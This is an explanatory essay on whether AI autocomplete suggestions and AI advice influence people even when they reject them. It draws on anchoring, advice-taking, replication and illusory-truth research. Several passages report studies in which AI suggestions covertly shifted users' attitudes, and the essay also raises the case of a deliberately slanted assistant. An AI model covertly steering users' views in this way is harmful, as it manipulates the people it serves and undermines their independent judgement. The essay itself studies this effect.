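# Which effects of merely seeing AI suggestions are likely to replicate

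## What counts as influence from a suggestion that was not accepted?

AI tools in email programs, word processors and messaging apps suggest phrases as a person types, usually in grey text at the cursor, and the person can insert them with one key. Other tools show an estimate or an answer beside the user's own work. People reject many of these suggestions. Researchers have begun to ask whether seeing a suggestion changes even the people who reject it. Psychologists have older evidence on this question, some of it solid and some discredited.

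Suppose a woman is writing a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. When she pauses, about two dozen words in favour of testing appear after her cursor. She reads them but doesn't accept them, and they vanish when she writes her own sentence. A survey afterwards asks where she stands on testing, from 1 (against) to 5 (in favour). Did the suggestion change her answer? Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues put 1,485 people through roughly this procedure, some with suggestions and some without. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted nothing, as Dolan reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). We need to know what this result measures before we can judge whether it will replicate.

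### Exposure without acceptance

Exposure-only influence is a change in a person caused by seeing a suggestion, apart from any change caused by accepting it. It is the difference between how a writer responds when a suggestion appears and how she would have responded, with the same essay and tool, if none had appeared at that moment. If she would have answered 3 without the suggestion and answers 4 with it, the influence is one point. Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions at once, so experimenters compare randomly assigned groups.

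A rejected suggestion can move a writer away from its view as well as towards it. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated AI assistant. One participant disagreed with a suggestion, wanted to "push back at it", and wrote about the same topic from the other side. People can also reject a suggestion without disbelieving it. Another participant called one "fine" but rejected it because they preferred their own phrasing.

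People who accept some suggestions also see others that they ignore, so exposure alone can influence them too, but its effect is harder to separate from the effect of accepting suggestions. Researchers therefore look at non-acceptors, the participants who saw suggestions and accepted none. But non-acceptors are self-selected and may well have had firmer views, or less patience with AI, before the experiment started, so comparing them with a whole control group can mislead.

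Accepting a suggestion differs from only seeing it, because the accepted words enter the essay under the writer's name, and stating a position oneself can change what one believes, an effect psychologists call self-persuasion. A writer who declines a suggestion but then writes a similar sentence is a borderline case, because she has persuaded herself but the suggestion prompted her to do so. Under the definition, this counts as exposure-only influence that works through her own writing.

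Somebody who asks for advice has already decided that it might be useful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested AI advice that participants could request in one experiment and could not avoid in a later one. The later experiment is closer to products that display recommendations nobody requested.

Being argued with is even less like seeing a suggestion and not accepting it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT received the respondent's answer to a question about economics and an instruction to persuade them of the view that academic economists share. The respondent and chatbot then exchanged three messages each, so the chatbot could fit its arguments to the person's objections. A completion at the cursor is only about a sentence long and disappears when the writer keeps typing. Strong results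 from persuasive conversations are therefore not evidence that merely seeing a completion persuades anyone.

### What may change

Six outcomes come up in this research.

| Outcome | A typical measure | In the testing essay |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimate | A number, set against a first guess or a control group | What percentage of colleges require test scores? |
| Rated truth | A rating from "definitely false" to "definitely true" | "Test scores predict college grades" |
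| Liking | A rating of appeal, or a choice between options | Which of two phrasings sounds better? |
| Attitude | Agreement with a position | Should schools use standardised tests? |
| Content of self-written text | Topics, words and tone in the sentences the writer typed herself | Does she bring up fairness? |
| Confidence | A rating of certainty, or the choice to answer "I don't know" | How sure is she of her position? |

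A suggestion can affect one of these without affecting another. The woman may write about fairness because the grey text mentioned it, yet not change her opinion. She may also keep her opinion but become less sure of it. On this point, Bhat and colleagues recall an old remark that the press may influence what people think about even when it fails to tell them what to think.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, participants who considered the advice less correct nevertheless moved further towards it. Predicting their behaviour only from their opinion of the advice would therefore have given the wrong result.

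Some apparent splits are less impressive. In the experiment behind *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion in view. With it, their text shared more words with the AI's output and more of its sentiment, while the rise in similarity of meaning was not statistically significant. It is tempting to conclude that suggestions alter wording and leave meaning alone. But on a common scale the two shifts were 0.29 for shared words and 0.26 for meaning, which is practically the same. One just reached the conventional line for significance and the other just missed it. (Participants were also free to adopt the AI's text, so these are not figures for exposure alone.)

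This affects how far older evidence applies. Solid evidence on numerical estimates is a reason to expect AI estimates to shift people's own estimates, but a much weaker reason to expect AI completions to change their political views.

### Three routes

If the grey text did change the woman's answer, it could have done so in at least three ways, only some of which are a reason for concern.

A writer who doesn't accept a suggestion may still have learned something from it. It might contain a fact that was new to her, or she might take it as a sign of what informed people think. It is reasonable to give weight to such evidence whether or not she wants to use its wording. When both her view and the suggestion are numerical estimates, we can calculate how much weight. Suppose her estimate has error variance *s*² and the advice has error variance *a*², both are unbiased, and their errors are independent.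 The most accurate weighted average then lies a share *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²) of the way from her estimate to the advice, which is halfway if the two are equally accurate.

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* puts the average at 39 percent across 129 data sets. At that average, someone who guesses 40 and then sees 60 ends up near 48, where 50 would have been best. Publication bias, if anything, seems to have made the 39 percent too high. In the experiment reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 participants moved less than a calculated optimum even when the adviser was more competent than they were. So movement towards a suggestion is not in itself a sign of manipulation, and people usually move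 less than the best use of the advice would require. This standard assumes honest advice, though. A deliberately slanted assistant is poor evidence, and its users may have no way of knowing that it is slanted.

A suggestion might also influence a person just by being present, whatever she thinks of it. According to the idea of numeric priming, a person who has seen a large number may then produce a larger number than she otherwise would, because large numbers are temporarily easier to recall. What the number refers to doesn't matter, so the effect should appear even when the number is plainly random. Social priming is a related but much bolder claim that incidental cues change people's later social behaviour or attitudes without their noticing.

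A suggestion can also change what comes to mind when someone forms an answer. *Anchoring Revisited* gives an example from research on estimates. People asked whether the annual mean temperature in Germany is higher or lower than 20°C tend to test the idea that it is 20°C by recalling what they know that fits. Their estimate then rests on a one-sided sample of their knowledge. Ease of recall can also affect judgments of importance. In an experiment in *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, participants rated theories as more important when they had a stronger feeling of knowing them.

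Something similar may happen when suggestions appear at the cursor. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said that topics such as misinformation would not have occurred to them unaided. These recollections came from a small group watching a replay of the session, so they cannot establish causes, but they are what one would expect if suggestions influenced writers in this way. It is hard to say in general whether such influence is objectionable. A reminder of a good reason helps, but a steady supply of reminders from only one side presumably does not.

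If people hear that the assistant is slanted or that its output is random, learning should shrink, but an automatic pull should persist. A change in what comes to mind might also persist, but it should depend on the content of the suggestion, and an experimenter could offset it by asking for reasons on the other side. Real cases will often involve more than one of these routes. Even for the pull of numbers, psychologists have proposed explanations of all three kinds. One is that participants trust an experimenter to mention only plausible values, which is a sort of learning.

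A demand effect can also be mistaken for influence. Participants who guess what the experimenters expect may answer accordingly without changing their minds. Williams-Ceci and colleagues placed their question about testing among unrelated ones to make that guess harder.

### When does an effect replicate?

Whether half a point on a five-point scale is a large difference depends on how much people's answers vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, which measures that variation. The result is the standardised effect size, written *d*, or *g* when it includes a correction for sampling bias. If people without suggestions average 3.0, people with suggestions average 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.5.

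At that size, the two groups still overlap by about 80 percent, according to *Investigative Interviewing Research*, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. If the shift is only a tenth of a point, the figure is about 53. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* treats these labels as arbitrary and gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with a *d* of only 0.1.

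Published effects tend to be too large because positive results are easier to publish than null ones, a pattern called publication bias. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. If half of 100 such trials were positive, journals would contain 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and a reader would think that about two in three succeed.

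Preregistration is a partial remedy. Researchers deposit a dated, public record of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data, so readers can tell what they planned from what they thought of later. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, warn against treating preregistration as a mark of quality. Most repositories do not review the plans, and few journals require anyone to compare the plan with the paper. A registered report is stricter because a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins and commits to publishing the results however they turn out.

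Published results differ greatly depending on whether studies were preregistered. *Preregistration in practice* describes one comparison in which 44 percent of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. In another, the median effect was 0.16 in preregistered publications and 0.36 in the rest. Researchers choose which studies to preregister, so part of the gap may come from differences in the hypotheses rather than from preregistration itself. Even so, it seems wise to discount any effect supported only by ordinary papers.

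A close replication keeps the original materials and procedure as far as possible, giving new participants the same essay question and the same completions. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by other means, perhaps with suggested email replies about a consumer product. Close replications are better at exposing false positives, while conceptual replications are better at showing how far a finding extends. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* adopts this distinction from earlier work.

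Nosek and Errington (2020) argue in *What is replication?* that a study is a replication only if either outcome would change one's confidence in the original claim. Many conceptual replications fail this condition. When the email study finds no effect, defenders can answer that email is different and remain just as confident in the original claim. A field can therefore accumulate successful conceptual replications without ever running one that could have counted against its claim.

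No replication is exact, and differences arise quickly in studies of AI. The testing experiment used completions from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. A new team could show the stored completions from the original, which would test the original claim more fairly, or generate new ones with a current model, which would reveal more about present tools. Occasionally, a difference that nobody considered proves decisive. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's demonstration on frog hearts that nerves act by releasing a chemical. Later attempts, including his own, failed until researchers realised that he had first used winter frogs and the later attempts had used summer frogs.

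*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers. For 49 percent of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and had the original pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which for two groups of equal size means a *d* of roughly 0.5 falling to 0.2. The share of papers that replicated depended on the criterion of success, ranging from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across the 13 criteria the project applied.

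An effect of unaccepted suggestions replicates when new studies by teams independent of the original team find it in the same direction, and the estimate is reliably above zero and large enough to matter. A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter, because with 5,000 people in each of two groups, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is significant.

Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, argues that small shifts matter because many people use the same model. To flip an election, he told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* rebuts this kind of argument in general. It could make any small effect look important, so the claim needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could turn out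 to be false. Naaman's reasoning could turn out to be false, because it requires the shift to last until polling day and to change votes as well as survey answers.

In the meantime, researchers can state the smallest effect worth caring about, and their reason for choosing it, before the data come in. They can then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than that size. Without one, a null result may only mean that the study was too small.

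## When does a number on the screen pull a person's estimate?

For about fifty years, psychologists have shown people a number, asked them to estimate something, and measured how far the estimates lean towards the number. They have studied the effects of incidental sentences for much less time. If AI suggestions affect people who don't accept them, the older evidence suggests that the effect is most likely to appear in numerical estimates. That evidence is sharply divided, though, and an AI estimate doesn't fit neatly on either side.

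### The two-step task

The defining feature of standard anchoring is an opening question that makes participants compare a number, called the anchor, with the quantity they are about to estimate. For example, one group is asked whether the percentage of colleges that require test scores is higher or lower than 20, and another whether it is higher or lower than 80. Everyone then gives a best estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the task famous in 1974. People give higher estimates after high anchors, even when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune or the last digits of their own Social Security number, which should make it clear that the anchor is uninformative.

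A common way to express the result is the anchoring index, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) traces to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995):

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the medians in our example are 35 and 56, the index is (56 − 35)/(80 − 20) = 21/60 = 0.35. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index compares groups. Nobody gave an estimate before seeing the anchor, so we can't tell how far any one person moved. We also can't tell which anchor shifted the estimates unless a third group answers without one.

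The index also leaves out how much people's estimates vary, which the standardised effect size (*d*) takes into account. If the group means differ by the same 21 points and the standard deviation is 25, *d* is 0.84.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average difference between estimates made after high and low anchors at *g* = 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). At that size, a random person from the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72 times in 100. The meta-analysis finds extensive publication bias, but the effect stays large after correction, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the same work, describes the reduction as small. Such a small reduction is unusual. When a large project retested 274 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, the median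 effect shrank by more than half.

Independent teams have also found standard anchoring. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating variation in replicability*, reproduced it across 36 samples. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, found it in three replications with 653 participants. Earlier work had linked the strength of anchoring to how much a person enjoys thinking, whether something else occupies their attention, and whether they have been warned about the effect, but none of these made a detectable difference in the three replications. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect users with a warning label. However, the preprint of the meta-analysis adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which mental load and attempts at debiasing did matter. The evidence that anchoring exists is much stronger than the evidence for any claim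 about what strengthens or weakens it.

The average of 0.825 is also a poor predictor of any particular case. About 94 percent of the variation between results in the meta-analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect is weaker, and may be absent, when the anchor is plainly random, when it measures something else (such as a weight before a question about length), or when it is merely present and nobody asks about it. The last condition is the main reason for caution in extending these findings to AI suggestions.

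### Numbers that nobody asks about

In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich asked 207 people to predict what percentage of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. The phone was called the P97 for some participants and the P17 for others. The average prediction was 58.1 percent in the P97 group and 51.9 percent in the P17 group (*d* = 0.30), although no question drew attention to the number in the name. If a number in a product name can shift estimates, then presumably any number on a screen can too, including an AI estimate that the user never looks at properly.

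*Many Labs 2* (2018), a later project that Klein also led, repeated the phone experiment with 6,826 people. The averages were 49.9 and 49.0 percent, and *d* fell to 0.04. The anchors differ by 80, so the original 6.2-point gap gives an anchoring index of about 0.08 and the repeat gives about 0.01, using means because we lack the medians. The confidence interval for the new *d* runs from −0.01 to 0.09. An effect of 0.30 is far outside that range, so the null result is informative. The original study was done on paper in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as anchors too. Eleven sites therefore ran the replication on paper, with 1,112 people, and got a *d* of −0.01.

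*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) tested claims such as that people will pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Its three studies found no statistically significant evidence for effects of this kind, but they did find robust standard anchoring. This comparison helps address the concern that participants were inattentive or that estimates of phone sales are too noisy to show an effect. Shanks and colleagues suggest that anchoring happens only when the situation requires people to think explicitly about the anchor. *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in the replication catalogue of the open-science network FORRT, counts these two attempts to repeat the 2008 work as failures.

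Replication Index's blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* explains how a small literature could still have seemed to support the effect. About 73 percent of the published tests of incidental anchoring were positive. The post estimates that only about 6 percent of all such tests would be positive, barely more than the 5 percent expected by chance, because the published results bunch just past the threshold for significance. After correction for publication bias, the average effect is close to zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nearly the same studies found an average effect of 0.40 even after a correction, and the post attributes the difference to which statistical test is taken from each paper. I would trust the preregistered replications more than either calculation, since they don't depend on such choices.

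The same post includes one exception. In auctions of 1,477 classic cars, the price of one car appeared to pull the price of the next, with a *d* of about 0.2. But bidders have good reason to consider the previous sale, since they can learn something from it about the mood of the room, so its price is more than a background number.

Subliminal anchoring takes the idea to its limit. In a study from 2005, a number flashed up ten times, for 33 milliseconds each time, behind a mask of symbols while participants stared at the screen, and it reportedly shifted their later estimates. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* lists one replication, a close and preregistered one with very high statistical power. It showed no sign of the effect, even after the team allowed for whether participants had noticed the flicker. Another study, from 2006, reported that hidden numbers influenced people who had to answer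 quickly. For that study too, FORRT lists a single failed replication, in which the pattern was if anything reversed. (Social priming, which made bolder claims for cues of this sort, has had a similar history.)

A number moves people's estimates considerably when they have to think about it, but if they merely see it, any effect is too small to distinguish from zero, even in very large samples.

### A solid effect without a solid explanation

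Knowing why standard anchoring works would help us work out whether an AI estimate should have the same effect, but the proposed explanations are less well supported than the effect itself.

Selective accessibility is the theory that the opening question brings one-sided knowledge to mind. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the main findings behind it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, treat the theory as falsified.

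A rival theory holds that an anchor distorts the scale. After a person thinks about 80, 50 feels low, so they use a different number for the same impression. The distortion should be brief, because the next number on the same scale would replace it. In Bahník (2021), *Anchoring without scale distortion*, participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors, all on one scale, and estimated the objects afterwards, when other anchors had come in between. Each estimate still leaned towards the anchor that the participant had compared with that particular object. This counts against the distortion theory. It also suggests that, on a screen full of numbers, the effect depends on comparing a particular number with a particular object, and that a later number about something else doesn't erase it.

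The oldest account says that people start from the anchor, move away from it in steps, and stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. They stop too early because a range of values is plausible, and they stop at the edge nearest the anchor. If so, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and their co-authors tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length lay below a high number or above a low one. Estimates after the high numbers were on average 1,567 kilometres longer, a very large effect, but a two-minute limit did not significantly increase it. One weakness of the test is that the hurried group worked about twice as fast but didn't report feeling more time pressure. The hints were also true, so some of the difference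 may reflect sensible use of the information they gave.

The theories' failures don't cast doubt on the anchoring effect itself, which is the difference between the estimates of people who considered a high number and those of people who considered a low one. Each theory predicts that difference, and the predictions that failed were about other things. But the failures do limit what we can infer about new cases. In two of the four time studies, participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number as usual, and anchoring weakened or vanished. No accepted theory would have predicted that. We therefore have to predict the effect of AI estimates from how closely seeing one resembles the situations in which anchoring is reliable.

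### Which kind of anchor is an AI estimate?

The woman writing about standardised tests now sees grey text after her cursor that reads "About 60 percent of colleges require test scores." She types something else and the text disappears. Later, she has to give that percentage in a survey.

She may never have taken in the number, because she was in the middle of a thought when it appeared and her next keystroke removed it. For her, the 60 was like the 97 in the phone's name, and the replications suggest that its effect will be close to zero.

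Or she may have read it, thought "surely that's too high", and written her own sentence for that reason. In that case she has, without being asked, compared the number with the thing it describes, which is what experimenters ask people to do in a standard anchoring study. If Shanks and colleagues are right that explicit thinking is what counts, her later estimate should lean towards 60, even though she rejected it. A person who considers a number carefully and turns it down may therefore be more influenced by it than a person who pays no attention.

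Both women would count as non-acceptors, and a record of their keystrokes would not show the difference. An average over all unaccepted suggestions will therefore depend on how many people evaluated what they saw, which will vary with the product's design. An estimate in a side panel is easy to ignore, while a dialogue in which users must choose "accept" or "reject" before continuing comes close to forcing the comparison. This is an inference, though. Standard anchoring experiments instruct people to compare, and a comparison someone makes in half a second without being told to may be weaker.

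An AI estimate also differs from a number spun on a wheel of fortune because it may be evidence. A random number carries no information about colleges, so any movement towards it is an error. A figure from a system that is often right about such things deserves some weight, and how much depends on its accuracy relative to hers. Suppose she would have guessed 40 and the AI's figure is 60. Under the rule for averaging independent estimates, 50 is the best answer only if the two are equally accurate. The best answer is 44 if the AI's error variance is four times hers, and 56 if hers is four times the AI's. Answering 50 would give the AI too much weight in the first case and too little in the second.

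Showing bias, then, requires evidence that people move towards a number they know is worthless, or that they move at least as far towards worse advice as towards better advice. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt report four experiments of the first kind. They told participants that the advice was useless, but participants still shifted towards it, even after the analysis accounted for deliberate use of the advice. Schultze and colleagues conclude that advice acts partly as an anchor.

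This is the best older evidence that advice can pull a person's estimate even when they have reason to reject the advice. However, participants in such tasks see the advice just before they revise an estimate, so they are bound to consider it, and some may have doubted that an experimenter would show them an uninformative number. A random number with an AI label would be a better test. Still, the result is what one would expect if considering a number is enough to produce a pull, even without believing it.

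### Measuring the movement

Research on advice usually records an estimate before the advice appears as well as after it. This lets researchers calculate the weight of advice for each person and each question:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 70 and ends at 49 has moved 9 of the 30 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if people don't move and 1 if they fully adopt the advice. It is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it.

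The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give misleading values when the two are close. A person who says 40, sees 42 and ends at 44 gets a weight of 2, although the 4-point change may just be second thoughts. Researchers often drop such cases and cap the remaining values at 0 and 1. How the weights are calculated can change both their size and which adviser appears more influential. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants received recommendations from an "enterprise" AI or a "personal" AI. Fitting a single weight for each AI across all rounds gave 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for the personal AI. Averaging each person's weights, after dropping cases where the first estimate and the advice were less than five units apart and capping extreme values, gave 0.38 and 0.41.

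Part of the reason is probably that fitting a single weight to all the answers gives large gaps more influence. Suppose a person ignores advice that is 10 points away and fully adopts advice that is 40 points away. Her average weight is 0.5, but the single weight that best fits both answers is 40²/(10² + 40²), or about 0.94. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so a fitted coefficient from one paper isn't directly comparable with an average from another.

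Advice can also change what a person believes without moving their best guess, and no version of the measure can detect this. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes a person's best guess from the range of answers they think possible. Someone who stays at 40 but now rules out 60 has a weight of advice of zero, even though the advice changed that range.

### The pathologists

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study in medicine, illustrates most of these difficulties. In the study, 28 pathology professionals looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The second round produced 560 judgments made with the AI's prediction in view.

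Rosbach and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier one and the AI's prediction. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. A variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1 averaged 0.51. The researchers take both results as evidence of moderate anchoring on the AI. The figures could be read to mean that experts move about halfway towards the AI's prediction.

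But the average weight can be 0.5 even if nobody moves halfway. Suppose that in every case the expert's first estimate is 40 and the AI's prediction is 70. In 280 cases the expert decides that the AI is right and answers 70. In the other 280 the expert decides that it is wrong and answers 40. The average final estimate is 55 and the average weight is exactly 0.5, even though the rejected predictions had no effect. Real data on advice also cluster, and the studies that Himmelstein (2022) examined show three peaks, at no movement, at full adoption and somewhere in between. In his model, people first make a quick decision to decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise do the more effortful averaging. So we can't tell from a mean of 0.5 whether rejected advice had a strong pull or none.

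The design also lacked a group that judged the images a second time without the AI. People's estimates for the same tissue will change after two weeks even without advice, and the second measure counts any change as movement towards the advice. If an expert says 40, then 35, and the AI predicts 70, the measure is 5/(35 + 5), or about 0.13, although the expert moved away from the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores direction.

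The fitted coefficients have a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose the AI has no influence, and each of the three numbers (first estimate, AI prediction, second estimate) is the true percentage plus its own independent error. A model that predicts the second estimate from the other two will then give each of them a coefficient of *T*/(2*T* + *e*), where *T* is the variance of the true percentages across images and *e* is the variance of each error. If *e* is a fifth of *T*, that is about 0.45. The AI's prediction gets this coefficient because it and the expert's second estimate both track the true percentage. Real experts surely repeat some of their own errors on the same image, which would raise the coefficient for their first estimate and lower the one for the AI. So I don't think the whole 0.44 is an artefact, but we can't tell from the study how much of it is influence.

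Even if the whole coefficient reflects the AI's influence, that influence may not be a bias. Without a countdown, the experts' estimates missed the true value by an average of 13.6 points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. Under the countdown, the average errors were 15.3 and 12.2. Advice that accompanies an improvement of this size may well deserve a weight near one half. The coefficient for the AI was also higher under the countdown, 0.48 against 0.41, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring under stress. But the averaging rule would also give the AI more weight under the countdown, because hurried experts made worse estimates on their own and had more to gain from the AI.

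Some estimates got worse after the experts saw the AI's prediction. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgments, about 7 percent, an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one, where the AI's prediction also was. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Anyone who gives weight to a good but fallible adviser will sometimes be misled, so these cases don't by themselves show that the experts relied on the AI too much. The AI's coefficient is more worrying, because it was smaller but still positive when the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the expert's own. The screen also showed which cells the AI had detected, which gave the experts some means of judging its predictions, and Rosbach and colleagues think the experts probably recognised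 the less reliable ones. If so, they gave poor advice less weight but didn't disregard it. However, an expert who only suspects an error should still give the prediction some weight, so this doesn't prove a bias either.

### Studies that come closer

To tell whether advice pulls people's estimates in general or whether some people adopt it while others ignore it, a study must measure how far each person moves. It must also randomize the content of the advice, because otherwise agreement with the advice could reflect a shared view of the truth. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did both, with 400 employees in South Korea. Participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, an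 aggressive portfolio or a conservative one, and could revise their own. OpenAI models from 2024 had generated both recommendations, but participants learned only that the advice came from an AI.

Participants were randomly assigned to see one of two recommendations, so the difference between the groups' final portfolios measures the influence of the content. That difference was 37 percent of the distance between the two recommendations, with a confidence interval from 30 to 43 percent. This ratio is calculated like the anchoring index, with two recommendations in place of two anchors. It is close to the 0.35 in our invented example, though participants here had good reason to treat the number as advice.

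The individual data show how the 37 percent came about. Seventy-seven participants, or 19 percent, changed nothing. The other 323 moved on average 0.51 of the way to the recommendation they had seen, with a median of 0.52, and most of them stopped somewhere between their own portfolio and the AI's. Counting the 77 as zeros brings the average weight of advice down to 0.41. So we can set aside the extreme story in which half the people adopt and half ignore. Compromise was the usual response. (The two recommendations also let us see why 0.41 and 0.37 needn't agree: the weight of advice compares each person with their own starting point, and some of them would have drifted in the same direction whichever portfolio they saw.)

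This doesn't really show that rejected advice pulls estimates, because a person who moves halfway toward a recommendation has accepted half of it. The 77 people who kept their original estimates are more likely to have rejected the recommendation, and its measured influence on them is zero. That doesn't rule out an automatic pull, which should move everyone a little, because the screen showed their earlier percentages next to the new boxes. They could have copied those numbers even if their views had shifted slightly.

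The people who thought poorly of the advice are more telling. Asked afterwards, 27 percent said their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 percent had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this still ended about 14 percent closer to the recommendation than they had started, compared with 26 percent for everybody else. They seem to have moved towards advice they considered worse. Choi and colleagues rightly warn against a causal reading, because participants gave this opinion after deciding and may have formed it to justify a small revision.

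Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested how an AI's verdict changes people's stated beliefs. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the messages a person receives.) In their preregistered experiment, 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then judged each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of before-and-after estimates, the average shift was 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict.

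The size of the shift depended on whether the verdict told participants something new. Those who already put the probability above about 62 percent didn't move, on average, when the AI said "over", and those below about 31 percent didn't move when it said "under". Somebody at 70 percent could still have gone to 80, so if the word "over" mechanically pulled estimates up, it should have raised these people's estimates too. They seem to have checked the verdict against their own view, found no conflict, and kept their estimates. That fits the idea that people shift because they evaluate the verdict, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that merely seeing it is enough.

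Participants moved most when the AI flatly contradicted a confident belief, which is the reverse of what Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the age of the person in the photograph. When it says "over", a participant who put the chance of "over" at 50 percent should raise it to 80, while one who put it at 5 percent should raise it only to about 17. Half of the participants didn't know how reliable the AI was, so there is no single correct answer for them. But the other half had received its accuracy figures and showed the same pattern. Perhaps a flat contradiction makes people suspect that they have missed something in the photograph, a sensible reaction that Bayes' rule in its simple form doesn't account for.

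Neither experiment asked participants to reject the advice outright before they answered again. Adding a "reject" button to the pension study would introduce selection on acceptance, because cautious investors would be more likely to reject the aggressive portfolio and bold ones the conservative portfolio. Comparing the two groups of rejecters would then mean comparing cautious people who had seen aggressive advice with bold people who had seen conservative advice. The rejected advice could look as if it had pushed people away even if it had pulled every one of them towards it.

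## Does repetition make a claim seem truer or an option more likeable?

Most suggested sentences contain a claim rather than a number. Suppose the grey text in the essay on testing reads "Test scores predict college grades." The writer types over it, and a week later she rates how true that statement is in a survey. She may rate it as truer because she has seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They also have evidence for the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more because they have encountered it before. The evidence for the illusory truth effect is stronger and comes from situations more like seeing an AI suggestion.

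### Seen once, rated later

In the standard experiment, people read a list of statements and do a task unrelated to their truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they see the same statements mixed with new ones and rate how true each one seems. Most of the statements are obscure trivia ("The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days"), so few participants know whether they are true. Researchers also repeat different statements for different participants, so that the repeated ones aren't simply more plausible. The illusory truth effect is the remaining difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements.

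Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977 that repetition makes a claim seem truer. Their participants rated statements again after two and four weeks, and repeated statements seemed more valid than new ones whether they were true or false, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*. Repetition was not evidence of truth here, because the same experimenters supplied both the repeated and the new statements.

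The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and because true statements also tend to be easy to process, people treat ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from. Two findings support this explanation. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that people rate statements in an easy-to-read font as truer. The effect of repetition can also reverse in people who have learned to associate ease with falsehood. Another account attributes the effect mainly to familiarity, the sense of having read something before. According to referential theory, a newer account, reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between its parts (here, test scores and college grades), so the statement seems more coherent next time. These accounts are compatible.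 *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* concludes from an analysis of response times that easier perception, a bias towards answering "true" and a faster build-up of evidence for truth all contribute.

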